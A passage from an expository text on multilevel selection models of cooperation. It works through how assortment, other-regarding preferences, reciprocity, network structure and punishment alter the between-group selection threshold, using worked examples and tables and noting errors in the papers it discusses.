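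When defectors make some effort, the temptation to defect is smaller, which raises the average payoff if cooperation survives, but all-defector groups are also more productive, which raises the threshold. If defectors exert an effort of 1 at λ = θ, cooperators with an effort of 2.5 bring the average payoff to 15 instead of 12.5. But cooperators with an effort of 5 now die out, because their threshold has risen to 1.25θ, and the population is left with the all-defector payoff of 9.

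The model fixes both effort levels in advance, so this calculation doesn't show how cooperators would come to adopt the second-best effort. Cooney and Mori's earlier result on groups that play different games suggests how selection could favour it. The type with the highest growth rate takes over, and that rate is λ times the long-run average payoff the type would reach alone. So if groups had the same θ but differed in how much effort their cooperators made, those with the second-best effort would win. This requires each group to keep its own standard of effort. If effort can mutate within a group, within-group selection favours individuals who make slightly less effort than the others, and without competition between groups, effort declines towards zero.

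## Assortment and concern for others within groups

The threshold λ* applies when individuals meet random members of their group and their success depends only on their own payoff. If cooperators tend to meet each other, or if individuals do better when their partners do well, defectors have a smaller advantage inside each group. Competition between groups can then be weaker and still sustain cooperation.

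### New payoffs for the same equation

One can account for a new rule about who meets whom by changing the payoffs, as Taylor and Nowak do for populations with a single level of selection, without solving the two-level replicator equation again. For each pairing of types, one calculates what each would earn on average under the new rule and uses the results as the new values of R, S, T and P. Individuals who follow the new rule then do as well as individuals who meet at random and play a game with the new payoffs.

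Cooney, in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, extends this method to competing groups by putting the new payoffs into the threshold formula

λ* = θ(T − R)/(R − P).

This works as long as the new payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma. If they form a hawk-dove game or a stag hunt, the results for that game apply.

A mechanism can lower the threshold by reducing T − R, the temptation to defect among cooperators, or by raising R − P, a group's gain from full cooperation. It can also change which mixture of cooperators and defectors earns a group the most.

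### Assortment

The biologist Alan Grafen introduced a simple model of assortment in 1979, in which an individual meets a partner of its own type with probability r and a random member of its group with probability 1 − r.

In a group with a fraction x of cooperators, a cooperator therefore meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, whatever the group's composition. A cooperator receives the benefit b that much more often, which offsets part of its cost, so the defector's advantage shrinks from c to c − rb. The group's average payoff is still (b − c)x, because every cooperator still pays c and gives b to somebody in the group. The threshold becomes

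λ* = (c − rb)θ/(b − c).

With b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.2, the temptation to defect falls from 1 to 0.4. An isolated group then takes 5.5 units of time to fall from 90 to 50 per cent cooperators, compared with 2.2 when members meet at random. If θ is 2, the threshold also falls from 1 to 0.4.

Suppose the relative strength of between-group selection, λ, is 0.6. This is too weak to sustain cooperation if partners meet at random. Assortment of r = 0.2 is also too weak by itself, because cooperation within a single group requires rb > c, or r above one third. Together they sustain an average payoff of 2 − 2 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, with a third of all individuals cooperating. A population that starts with the density 2(1 − x), the earlier example for θ = 2, is already at this steady state.

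For b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, the threshold for λ is 1 − 3r. Neither mechanism alone is enough for cooperation if r is below one third and λ is below 1, but the two together are enough in exactly half of that region, where λ is above 1 − 3r.

Cooney and colleagues restate the threshold as a minimum ratio of benefit to cost:

b/c > 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + rθ).

With the same r, λ and θ, the required ratio is 2.6. Group competition alone would require 4.33, and assortment alone would require 5.

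### Who meets whom, and who lives with whom

Cooney notes in the 2020 draft of the same paper that earlier work used assortment to form groups, whereas in this model the groups already exist and assortment affects only who plays with whom within them.

Groups differ more from each other when similar individuals settle together, as Wilson's insect larvae do, or leave together when a group splits, but a defector still earns c more than a cooperator in the same group. If similar individuals instead pair up inside existing groups, the defector's advantage shrinks in each group, but the groups don't become more different.

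The Price equation shows how the two kinds of assortment combine. The between-group term is still (b − c)V_B, but the within-group term is now −(c − rb)V_W. If k is the between-group share of the variance, V_B/V, cooperators increase over one generation if

b × [k + r(1 − k)] > c.

In Wilson's example, five mothers per plant gave a k of 0.2, which was too low for cooperators to increase. If the larvae on each plant also sorted themselves with r = 0.2, the term in brackets would be 0.36 and the product 1.08, so cooperators would increase.

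The model takes r as given, and it is not obvious what would produce it. Cooney's draft suggests active linking, a model by Jorge Pacheco and colleagues in which individuals make and break ties according to the payoffs they get from them. Everyone gets a higher payoff from a cooperator than from a defector, so cooperators would tend to drop defectors, leaving defectors linked to each other.

Keeping r constant is a strong assumption, because the threshold depends on how often defectors meet each other in groups made up almost entirely of cooperators. At r = 0.2, a defector must meet another defector a fifth of the time, even if only one member in a thousand defects. A lone defector has no other defector to meet, so assortment by type cannot reduce its advantage. Cooperators could reduce it by refusing to interact with the defector, because having no partner in the donation game gives a payoff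 of 0, the same as meeting a defector. But they would have to recognise the defector, which would gain by passing for a cooperator.

### Counting the partner's payoff

Partners can also meet at random, with each one's success depending partly on the other's payoff. Cooney's model of other-regarding preferences gives an individual's own payoff a weight of 1/(1 + F) and its partner's a weight of F/(1 + F). The other-regarding weight F ranges from 0, where only the individual's own payoff counts, to 1, where both count equally. Taylor and Nowak use the same payoffs to represent kin selection, with genetic relatedness in place of F.

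Two partners of the same type earn the same, so weighting their payoffs changes nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector's payoff becomes (b − Fc)/(1 + F) and the cooperator's becomes (Fb − c)/(1 + F). The temptation to defect among cooperators is then

(b − Fc)/(1 + F) − (b − c) = (c − Fb)/(1 + F).

The two weights add up to 1, so the pair's total stays the same, and so does the group's average payoff of (b − c)x. The threshold is therefore

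λ* = (c − Fb)θ/((1 + F)(b − c)).

In the running example with F = 0.2, the defector's payoff against a cooperator falls from 3 to 2.33 and the cooperator's rises from −1 to −0.33. The temptation to defect is 0.33, which equals the threshold when θ = 2.

| r or F | λ* with assortment r | λ* with weight F | Average payoff at λ = 0.6 with r | Average payoff at λ = 0.6 with F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
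| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 1.74 |

(Cooney's printed formula for the average payoff with weight F has an extra division by R − P, which would give 1.44 instead of 0.89. The general formula for the average payoff does not contain it.)

Both thresholds reach zero at c/b, which is one third here, because selection within groups then no longer opposes cooperation. Below that point, the weight F gives a slightly lower threshold than assortment because the weighted payoffs are divided by 1 + F. This division keeps the pair's total constant, but it also brings the partners' payoffs closer together, which slows selection within groups. Without the division, and with groups still competing on their actual payoffs, the threshold at F = 0.2 would be 0.4, the same as with assortment.

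In a general prisoner's dilemma, the two mechanisms have these effects:

| | Temptation to defect | Group's gain from full cooperation | Best group composition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random partners, own payoff only | T − R | R − P | Depends on the game |
| Assortment r | T − R − r(T − P) | R − P | Moves towards full cooperation if a mixture was best |
| Other-regarding weight F | T − R − F(T − S)/(1 + F) | R − P | Unchanged |

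Both mechanisms lower the threshold only by reducing the temptation to defect, without changing what a group gains from full cooperation. (Cooney and colleagues write in one passage that the mechanisms increase this temptation, but their formulas show a decrease.) The last column matters only in games where a mixed group earns more than an all-cooperator group.

### Reaching the best mixture

In the earlier example of such a game, with T = 2.5, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −1, a mixed pair earns an average of 0.75 each, while two cooperators earn 0.5 each. The average payoff is therefore highest, at 0.5625, in a group with 75 per cent cooperators, but competition between groups cannot raise the long-run average above 0.5.

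Assortment makes cooperation easier to sustain in this game too. With θ = 2, the threshold falls from 8 to 3 at r = 0.5. But assortment also reduces the number of mixed pairs, which are the most productive. In a group with 75 per cent cooperators, 37.5 per cent of pairs are mixed if partners meet at random, but only 18.75 per cent are mixed at r = 0.5. This lowers the group's average payoff from 0.5625 to 0.47. Full cooperation, with an average payoff of 0.5, then becomes the best composition, but only because assortment has reduced the payoff of mixed groups.

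The weight F does not affect who meets whom, so a group with 75 per cent cooperators still earns 0.5625. What changes is how selection acts inside the group. At F = 1, each individual's success depends on half of what the pair earns together:

- With a defector as partner, a cooperator counts as earning 0.75 and a defector as earning 0, so cooperating is better.
- With a cooperator as partner, a cooperator counts as earning 0.5 and a defector as earning 0.75, so defecting is better.

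The two types do equally well when 0.5x + 0.75(1 − x) equals 0.75x, which happens at x = 0.75. Cooperators increase when there are fewer than this and decrease when there are more. Selection within the group therefore leads to the composition that is best for the group.

This follows from a general property of the model. At F = 1, the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's success is exactly half the slope of the collective payoff, so

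dx/dt = x(1 − x)G′(x)/2.

The share of cooperators rises when a larger share would raise the group's average payoff and falls when a larger share would lower that payoff. Individual and group interests are then the same.

The table shows the long-run average payoff in this game with λ = 16 and θ = 2.

| r or F | With assortment r | With weight F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
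| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Assortment can do better at intermediate values, but it never raises the average payoff above 0.5. The weight F raises it above 0.5 when F exceeds 0.75. Selection within a group then leads to a stable mixture that earns more than an all-cooperator group, and competition between groups makes no further difference.

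F = 1 does not guarantee the best outcome in every group, because selection that only increases a group's average payoff can stop before reaching the highest one. Suppose T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = −2. A mixed pair earns a total of 1, less than the 2 that two defectors earn, so the first cooperators in a group of defectors reduce its average payoff. Selection at F = 1 removes them, and a group reaches full cooperation only if it starts with more than 25 per cent cooperators. Under strong assortment, even rare cooperators mostly meet each other, so in this game they can spread from very small numbers if r is above 0.75. With F = 1, groups that start above 25 per cent could also spread cooperation by outcompeting the others, since any λ above 0 is enough in such a game.

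### What the weight F represents

Each individual in this model always cooperates or always defects, whatever the value of the weight F. F changes how many offspring individuals leave, or how often others imitate them. The name "other-regarding preferences" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that individuals care about others and choose their actions accordingly.

One can rewrite an individual's weighted payoff as

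own payoff − F/(1 + F) × (own payoff − partner's payoff).

This is what the individual would have left if the partner who earned more handed over a fixed part of the difference. At F = 0.2 that part is one sixth, so a defector who earns 3 from a cooperator who earns −1 hands over 0.67, leaving them with 2.33 and −0.33. At F = 1 they split everything equally. The model therefore fits partners who share their food or earnings. If payoff stands for how likely someone is to be imitated, the model also fits people who are less inclined to copy someone whose partner did badly. In that case, the people choosing whom to copy are the ones concerned for others.

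If success depends only on an individual's own material payoff, F has no effect. A defector that regrets its partner's loss has as many offspring as one that does not, so the threshold in the running example goes back to 1.

Concern for others can still have an effect if it changes what individuals do. In the donation game, someone who values a partner's payoff F times as much as their own values cooperating at Fb − c. With b = 3 and c = 1, individuals cooperate if F is above one third and defect if it is below. If reproduction depends on material payoff, they are the cooperators and defectors of the original game, and the threshold is again 1. An F of 0.2, which lowered the threshold to 0.33 when it affected success directly, now has no effect.

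The result for F = 1 is vulnerable in the same way. In the game where a mixture is best, people who weight both payoffs equally could each cooperate 75 per cent of the time and earn 0.5625 on average. Someone among them who cared only about their own payoff would always defect and earn 1.875. This indifference to others' payoffs would spread if people inherited or copied it.

### How concern for others could evolve

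Selection can favour concern for relatives. W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964 that evolution leads individuals to value a relative's fitness in proportion to how closely they are related. For full siblings, this would mean F = 0.5. In *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (2000), the economist Theodore Bergstrom examines when this is right.

Bergstrom compares two ways of scoring behaviour towards relatives. Inclusive fitness adds a relative's payoff, multiplied by relatedness, to one's own, so it counts the help an individual gives. Apart from the division by 1 + F, this is the F model. Personal fitness, Grafen's measure, counts the help an individual receives from relatives who are likely to behave the same way. This is the assortment model. Bergstrom calls it "semi-Kantian" because it amounts to acting as if one's relative would copy one's action with probability r.

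In additive games, where the effect of one individual's help does not depend on what the other does, both measures lead to the same behaviour. The donation game is additive, so the threshold is c/b whether the mechanism depends on r or F. In other games, the two measures can give different directions of selection, as Grafen showed for the hawk-dove game. The game in which a mixture is best is another example.

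Suppose pairs of full siblings play that game, a higher payoff improves their chance of survival, and all of them defect. A mutation then appears that makes its carriers cooperate. A carrier's sibling also carries it with probability one half, so a carrier's average payoff is half of 0.5 plus half of −1, or −0.25. Defectors with defecting siblings earn 0, so the mutation dies out. By inclusive fitness, a cooperator with a defecting sibling scores −1 plus half of 2.5, or 0.25, so the mutation should spread. This prediction fails because half of the carriers have a cooperating sibling, and two cooperators earn less together than a mixed pair.

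*Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* defends the inclusive-fitness approach. It shows that one can make any payoff matrix additive, without changing how selection acts, by recalculating the costs and benefits. One can therefore apply inclusive fitness to such games, but this does not justify the F model, which puts the weight on the partner's original payoff.

Bergstrom also found a case in which inclusive fitness gives the right answer without any recalculation. Siblings often have different roles, such as older and younger, and separate genes may control behaviour in each. Suppose the mutation makes its carriers cooperate only when they are the older sibling. An older carrier earns −1. A younger carrier defects, but half the time it has an older sibling who cooperates, so it earns 1.25 on average. Carriers are equally likely to be older or younger, so their average is 0.125 and the mutation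 spreads. After that, a mutation that made younger siblings cooperate would not spread. Every pair then has one cooperator and one defector, which is the most productive combination, and older siblings behave as if a younger sibling's survival mattered half as much as their own.

The same game with the same relatedness can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on how genes control it. The two measures differ less when individuals can cooperate to any degree. Bergstrom shows that a very small change in cooperation then brings no gain at the same levels under both measures, although they can still differ on whether a larger change would.

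Relatedness can explain a weight of 1 only among genetically identical individuals. Competition between groups could favour concern for unrelated partners if that concern took the form of a custom of sharing. Cooney and Mori's result implies that the type of group with the highest growth rate, λG(1) − θπ(1), takes over if cooperation can survive in it. At λ = 0.6 and θ = 2, this rate is 0.53 for groups whose members share as in the F model with F = 0.2. It is −0.8 for groups that do not share, below the rate of 0 for all-defector groups. The sharing groups therefore take over if each group keeps its own custom.

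But defectors inside a sharing group do better if they keep everything they earn, because they get 3 from a cooperator instead of 2.33. The temptation to defect and the threshold both return to 1, so at λ = 0.6 cooperation disappears unless something makes defectors share.

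## Reciprocity and social networks within groups

A custom of sharing breaks down if defectors can ignore it, but cooperators can also refuse to help defectors, which doesn't require the defectors' consent. Each refusal saves the cooperator the cost c of helping, whereas costly punishment leaves the punisher worse off. Biologists call this refusal to help defectors reciprocity. It is direct if individuals refuse to help those who defected against them, and indirect if they refuse those with a reputation for defecting against anybody.

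### Indirect reciprocity

*Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* uses a simple model of reputation by Nowak and Karl Sigmund. Cooperators always help each other. When a cooperator meets a defector, it recognises the defector with probability q and refuses to help. Otherwise it helps as usual. The average payoffs in the donation game are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
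| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator's payoff | b − c | −(1 − q)c |
| Defector's payoff | (1 − q)b | 0 |

The temptation to defect among cooperators is (1 − q)b − (b − c), which simplifies to c − qb. The group's gain from full cooperation is still b − c, because an all-cooperator group has nobody to refuse. The threshold is therefore

λ* = (c − qb)θ/(b − c),

and rearranging λ > λ* gives

b/c > 1 + (1 − q)θ/(λ + qθ).

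With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, recognising one defector in five lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.4. Assortment of r = 0.2 has the same effect, because in a group of almost all cooperators, a defector receives no help in a fifth of its encounters under either mechanism.

The two mechanisms differ in mixed groups. Assortment reduces the defector's advantage by the same amount in every group, but with recognition the advantage depends on the fraction of cooperators, x:

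π(x) = (1 − q)c − q(b − c)x.

At q = 0.2 this is 0.4 in a group of cooperators and 0.8 in a group of defectors. A cooperator surrounded by defectors gets no help, so recognition reduces its costs by only a fifth. With recognition, an isolated group takes 4.4 units of time to fall from 90 to 50 per cent cooperators, compared with 5.5 under assortment of 0.2 and 2.2 with neither mechanism.

Refusals also lower the group's average payoff, since each one saves c but prevents a benefit of b. The average payoff becomes (b − c)x[1 − q(1 − x)]. With q = 0.2, a group with equal numbers of each type earns 0.9 instead of 1.

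### When cooperators recognise enough defectors

Whenever recognition is imperfect (q < 1), a lone cooperator in a group of defectors does worse than they do because (1 − q)c is positive, so all-defection is stable within the group. But with assortment, a lone cooperator can spread once r exceeds c/b.

If q exceeds c/b, a lone defector in a group of cooperators also does worse than they do. Selection within the group then works as in a stag hunt, and the group reaches full cooperation if its initial share of cooperators is above

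(1 − q)c / (q(b − c)).

| q (with b = 3, c = 1) | Share of cooperators a group must start with |
| --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 93% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Any amount of competition between groups is now enough for full cooperation, provided some groups start above this share. Suppose q is 0.4 and the groups start with the density 2(1 − x), so that a third of all individuals cooperate. Cooperation would die out in a single well-mixed population with the same proportion of cooperators. But about 6 per cent of the groups start with more than 75 per cent cooperators. These groups move to full cooperation and a payoff of 2, while the others move to full defection and a payoff of 0. Even at λ = 0.1, the all-cooperator groups then grow from 6 per cent of groups to half in about 14 units of time. But if every group starts below 75 per cent, cooperation disappears at any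 λ.

### Where reputations come from

The model assumes that cooperators never mistake each other for defectors. If they wrongly refuse each other in a fraction e of encounters, a cooperator among cooperators earns (1 − e)(b − c). Defection is then unprofitable in such a group only if q exceeds [c + e(b − c)]/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, an error rate of 10 per cent raises the required q from 0.33 to 0.4.

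A refusal to help can also look like defection to somebody who doesn't know the partner's reputation. Whether it harms the refuser's reputation depends on the group's social norm. Under a norm called stern judging, for example, refusing to help a person with a bad reputation counts as good, and helping them counts as bad. Cooney points to work by Francisco Santos, Fabio Chalub and Jorge Pacheco in which competition between groups leads to the norms that support the most cooperation.

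Groups that keep track of reputations could take over in the same way as groups with a custom of sharing. At λ = 0.6, θ = 2 and q = 0.2, their growth rate is 0.4, compared with 0 for all-defector groups.

People also belong to several groups at once. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, extend models of reputation to include this. They find that under a range of realistic conditions, reputation in a smaller group undermines reputation in a larger one. For instance, an official who gives jobs to relatives may gain standing in the family at the expense of the state. A high q within small groups therefore does not guarantee cooperation in the larger group that contains them.

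### Direct reciprocity

Direct reciprocity requires the same partners to meet repeatedly. The best-known strategy for such games is tit-for-tat, popularized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose that the other players in the group always defect, and that after each round the game continues with probability δ, so it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

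Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) over the whole game. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, it loses c in the first round and then stops helping. The defector gains b once and nothing after that. Two defectors earn 0.

The temptation to defect among tit-for-tat players is therefore

b − (b − c)/(1 − δ) = (c − δb)/(1 − δ).

An all-tit-for-tat group gains (b − c)/(1 − δ) over an all-defector group. When one divides the temptation by this gain to get the threshold, the factors of 1 − δ cancel, so

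λ* = (c − δb)θ/(b − c), or b/c > 1 + (1 − δ)θ/(λ + δθ).

(The main table in the 2022 preprint by Cooney and colleagues has (1 − δ)λ + δθ as the denominator. One gets this by combining individual payoffs for the whole game with group payoffs for a single round. The appendix has the correct version. The preprint also lists direct reciprocity as raising the temptation to defect, but the temptation falls as δ rises, whether one counts payoffs per round or over the whole game.)

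These formulas are the same as for indirect reciprocity, with δ in place of q. A defector exploits a tit-for-tat player only in the first round, which on average makes up a fraction 1 − δ of the game. Under indirect reciprocity, a defector exploits a fraction 1 − q of the cooperators it meets. Cooney shows that the two models have the same long-run behaviour if payoffs are measured per round.

The stag hunt results therefore also apply here. With b = 3 and c = 1, a defector in a tit-for-tat group does worse than the other members if δ exceeds one third, which means that games last more than 1.5 rounds on average. If games last ten rounds on average, tit-for-tat takes over any group in which at least 6 per cent of members play it at the start. A single tit-for-tat player among defectors still does worse than they do, because it loses c to every new partner.

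As mentioned earlier, direct reciprocity is the exception to the limit on a population's long-run average payoff. Tit-for-tat players can earn more over the whole game than the one-round payoff b − c. Cooney calls this improvement somewhat artificial, because a longer game offers more total payoff. The average payoff per round still stays within the limit.

### Cooperators who never refuse

Both models leave out individuals who help everybody. In a group without defectors, unconditional cooperators do as well as tit-for-tat players, so selection does not keep them rare. But if they become common by chance, defectors can exploit them.

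Suppose a fraction y of a group's members help unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat. A lone defector loses future help only from the tit-for-tat players, so its net gain from defecting is c − δ(1 − y)b per round. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, defection is advantageous when more than 63 per cent of members help unconditionally. The same calculation applies to reputation, with q in place of δ.

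Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Nowak studied a single population with all three strategies and found that it can cycle instead of settling down. It is unclear how competition between groups affects these cycles, because the two-level equation would have to track three strategies in each group, which Cooney leaves for future work. The thresholds for reciprocity therefore assume that everyone who cooperates also refuses to cooperate with known defectors.

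### Cooperation on a network

So far, any member of a group could meet any other. Suppose instead each member has k fixed neighbours in a large random network and plays the donation game with each of them, so a cooperator loses kc of payoff in total. A member's offspring or imitators also live next to it. Cooperators therefore tend to have cooperators as neighbours, even though members don't recognise one another.

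Whether this clustering helps depends on how individuals replace each other. Hisashi Ohtsuki, Nowak and colleagues studied three rules:

- **Death-birth:** a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with chances that rise with their payoffs.
- **Birth-death:** an individual reproduces, with a chance that rises with its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
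- **Imitation:** a random individual reconsiders its strategy and either keeps it or copies a neighbour, with chances that rise with the payoffs of those involved.

The analysis tracks how often neighbours have the same strategy. In a group where each individual has k neighbours and a fraction x of individuals cooperate, a defector's neighbour cooperates with probability x(k − 2)/(k − 1). This probability is higher by 1/(k − 1) for a cooperator's neighbour.

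Now suppose that an individual dies and that its neighbours include a cooperator and a defector, which compete for the gap. Each of the two has k − 1 neighbours besides the one that died. Since each of these is more likely to cooperate by 1/(k − 1) if it belongs to the cooperator, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It therefore receives b more, but it pays kc. Under death-birth updating, selection within a single group favours cooperation if

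b/c > k.

With three neighbours the benefit has to exceed three times the cost, and with ten neighbours ten times.

Under birth-death updating, an individual's offspring replaces one of its own neighbours, so competitors are next to each other. When a cooperator competes with a defector, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefit, but only the cooperator bears the cost. As a result, cooperation cannot spread in a single group, however large the benefit.

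Under imitation, an individual reconsidering its strategy compares its neighbours' payoffs both with each other and with its own. The required ratio is k + 2.

### Networks in competing groups

To add competition between groups, Cooney and colleagues use a result by Ohtsuki and Nowak. Selection on a network goes in the same direction as in a well-mixed group with altered payoffs, in which a fixed amount passes from one partner to the other whenever a cooperator meets a defector. For death-birth updating in the donation game, the temptation to defect becomes

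k(kc − b) / ((k + 1)(k − 2)).

As with assortment, the group's average payoff is still (b − c)x. Putting these into the threshold formula gives

b/c > 1 + k(k − 1)θ / ((k + 1)(k − 2)λ + kθ).

For birth-death updating, the temptation is kc/(k − 2) and the rule is b/c > 1 + kθ/((k − 2)λ). The table shows the required ratios for θ = 2 and λ = 4.

| Neighbours, k | Death-birth, single group | Death-birth, competing groups | Birth-death, competing groups |
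| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1.545 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.483 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.483 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.490 | 1.56 |
| Well-mixed group | No ratio is enough | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Competition between groups makes cooperation much easier in every row. It also changes the best number of neighbours under death-birth updating from three, the smallest the model allows, to seven or eight. With three neighbours, cooperation then needs a higher ratio than in a well-mixed group.

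This happens because cooperation spreads in a single group only if selection changes direction, which is easiest with few neighbours, whereas in competing groups it can survive while selection within groups still opposes it. The strength of that selection therefore also matters in competing groups. With three neighbours, the altered payoffs give a temptation of 3(3c − b)/4. When c = 1, this is 0 if b = 3 and 1.125 if b = 1.5, compared with 1 in a well-mixed group.

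In this model, death-birth updating raises the temptation to defect when b/c is below 1 + 2/k. Cooperation can survive at such low ratios only if groups compete strongly, so having few neighbours hurts cooperation only under strong competition. The network lowers the b/c that cooperation needs to survive if k exceeds 2λ/θ, which is 4 for the values in the table. At λ = 1, a network with three neighbours per individual lowers the required b/c from 3 to 2.2.

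Birth-death updating hurts cooperation for every number of neighbours k in this model, because the temptation kc/(k − 2) is always greater than c. With three neighbours, the temptation is 3c.

### The speed of selection on a network

Comparing these temptations with the one in a well-mixed group is problematic because Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for selection on a network measures time in units that depend on k. The equation still gives the direction of selection, which is all that matters in a single group. But λ compares the speed of selection between groups with the speed within them, so both speeds must be measured in the same units of time.

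One can work out the speed from the probabilities given above. A cooperator's neighbour is a defector with probability (1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1), compared with 1 − x in a well-mixed group. Under birth-death updating, a defector next to a cooperator earns c more per game. The share of cooperators therefore falls at the rate

c x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1).

This is slower than the c x(1 − x) of a well-mixed group, because defectors can replace cooperators only where the two types are neighbours. With three neighbours, the decline takes twice as long. Under death-birth updating, the same reasoning gives

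(c − b/k) x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1),

which is slower still. With θ = 2 and λ = 4, these speeds lead to the following ratios:

| Neighbours, k | Death-birth: published rule | Death-birth: same clock | Birth-death: published rule | Birth-death: same clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.545 | 1.15 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.23 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.483 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.490 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.47 |

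When time is measured in the same units, networks help cooperation under both update rules, and fewer neighbours are always better. The change in time units causes both the harm from birth-death updating and the advantage of seven or eight neighbours. Cooney and colleagues note that a rigorous derivation may require careful analysis of the relative rates of selection within and between groups. Their equation for selection on networks also assumes that selection within groups is weak.

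The updating rules are also in some doubt, at least for people. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) report in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* that experiments with human players seem to confirm that b/c must exceed k. The models assume that players imitate their more successful neighbours, but the players in these experiments did not. Dercole and colleagues instead explain the result by direct reciprocity and forward-looking choices. If they are right, the rule for single groups may hold for people even though the model behind it does not, and one cannot assume that its extension to competing groups also holds.

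### Games in which a mixed group does best

Reciprocity and networks also change which groups earn the most. In the earlier game with T = 2.5, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −1, a well-mixed group does best with 75 per cent cooperators, which gives an average payoff of 0.5625. If cooperators recognise a third of defectors, the collective payoff becomes

G(x) = x − 0.5x²,

and full cooperation is best, with a payoff of 0.5. A network with three neighbours produces exactly the same formula. Recognition prevents a third of the help that cooperators would give to defectors, and the network halves the number of mixed pairs. Either change lowers the payoff of a group with 75 per cent cooperators to 0.47, as assortment of r = 0.5 does.

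With four neighbours, a group does best when 87.5 per cent of its members cooperate, but the population concentrates at 75 per cent even when competition between groups is extremely strong. In all these cases, the long-run average payoff cannot exceed 0.5.

Full cooperation can be the best composition for a group without being stable. In this game, a lone defector among cooperators does worse than they do only if q exceeds 0.8. Under death-birth updating, full cooperation is never stable in a prisoner's dilemma where a mixed group does best, however many neighbours each individual has. Selection within groups can at most preserve a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

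### Comparing the mechanisms

The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that each mechanism requires in the donation game. The examples use θ = 2, λ = 4, k = 8 and r = F = q = δ = 0.2. For reciprocity, the single-group ratio is sufficient only if the group also starts with enough cooperators. The network rows give Cooney and colleagues' published rules. If these rows used the same time scale as the others, the last column would show 1.36 for death-birth updating and 1.43 for birth-death updating.

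| Mechanism within groups | Single group: b/c above | Example | Competing groups: b/c above | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (well-mixed) | No ratio is enough | – | 1 + θ/λ | 1.5 |
| Assortment r | 1/r | 5 | 1 + (1 − r)θ/(λ + rθ) | 1.36 |
| Other-regarding weight F | 1/F | 5 | 1 + (1 − F)θ/((1 + F)λ + Fθ) | 1.31 |
| Indirect reciprocity q | 1/q | 5 | 1 + (1 − q)θ/(λ + qθ) | 1.36 |
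| Direct reciprocity δ | 1/δ | 5 | 1 + (1 − δ)θ/(λ + δθ) | 1.36 |
| Network, death-birth | k | 8 | 1 + k(k − 1)θ/((k + 1)(k − 2)λ + kθ) | 1.48 |
| Network, imitation | k + 2 | 10 | 1 + k(k + 1)θ/((k + 3)(k − 2)λ + kθ) | 1.51 |
| Network, birth-death | No ratio is enough | – | 1 + kθ/((k − 2)λ) | 1.67 |

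## Punishment, institutions and conflict between groups

Reciprocity works by withholding help from defectors. This is impossible when a benefit reaches everybody at once, as the defence of a village does. Cooperators can still fine, beat or shame a defector, but usually at some loss to themselves. Those who accept this loss engage in altruistic punishment.

*Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (Cooney, 2024) adds punishers to the donation game. A group has a fraction y of defectors and a fraction z of punishers, and the rest are cooperators who help but never punish. A defector loses p for each punisher it meets. A punisher loses k for each defector it meets, and sometimes also a fixed amount q for being ready to punish, for instance by keeping watch.

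| | Average payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary cooperator | b(1 − y) − c |
| Defector | b(1 − y) − pz |
| Punisher | b(1 − y) − c − q − ky |

Ordinary cooperators earn q + ky more than punishers, although they benefit just as much if punishment deters defection. Even if punishment sustains cooperation, individuals therefore have an incentive to leave the punishing to others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

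If punishing has no fixed cost, punishers and ordinary cooperators earn the same in a group without defectors, so ordinary cooperators can become common by chance, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. A lone defector does worse than the others only if pz exceeds c, so with c = 1 and p = 2, more than half the group has to punish. With a fixed cost, ordinary cooperators always earn more than punishers, and a group that contains all three types ends in universal defection.

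### Why punishment can be cheap

The cost of cooperating is c however many others cooperate, but the cost of punishing depends on how many defectors there are. With k = 0.1 and no fixed cost, a punisher's payoff is 0.05 lower than an ordinary cooperator's when half the group defects, and only 0.001 lower when 1 per cent does. Even weak competition between groups might offset such a small disadvantage. But punishers have to become common first, and a lone punisher among defectors bears the cost k in every encounter and receives no help.

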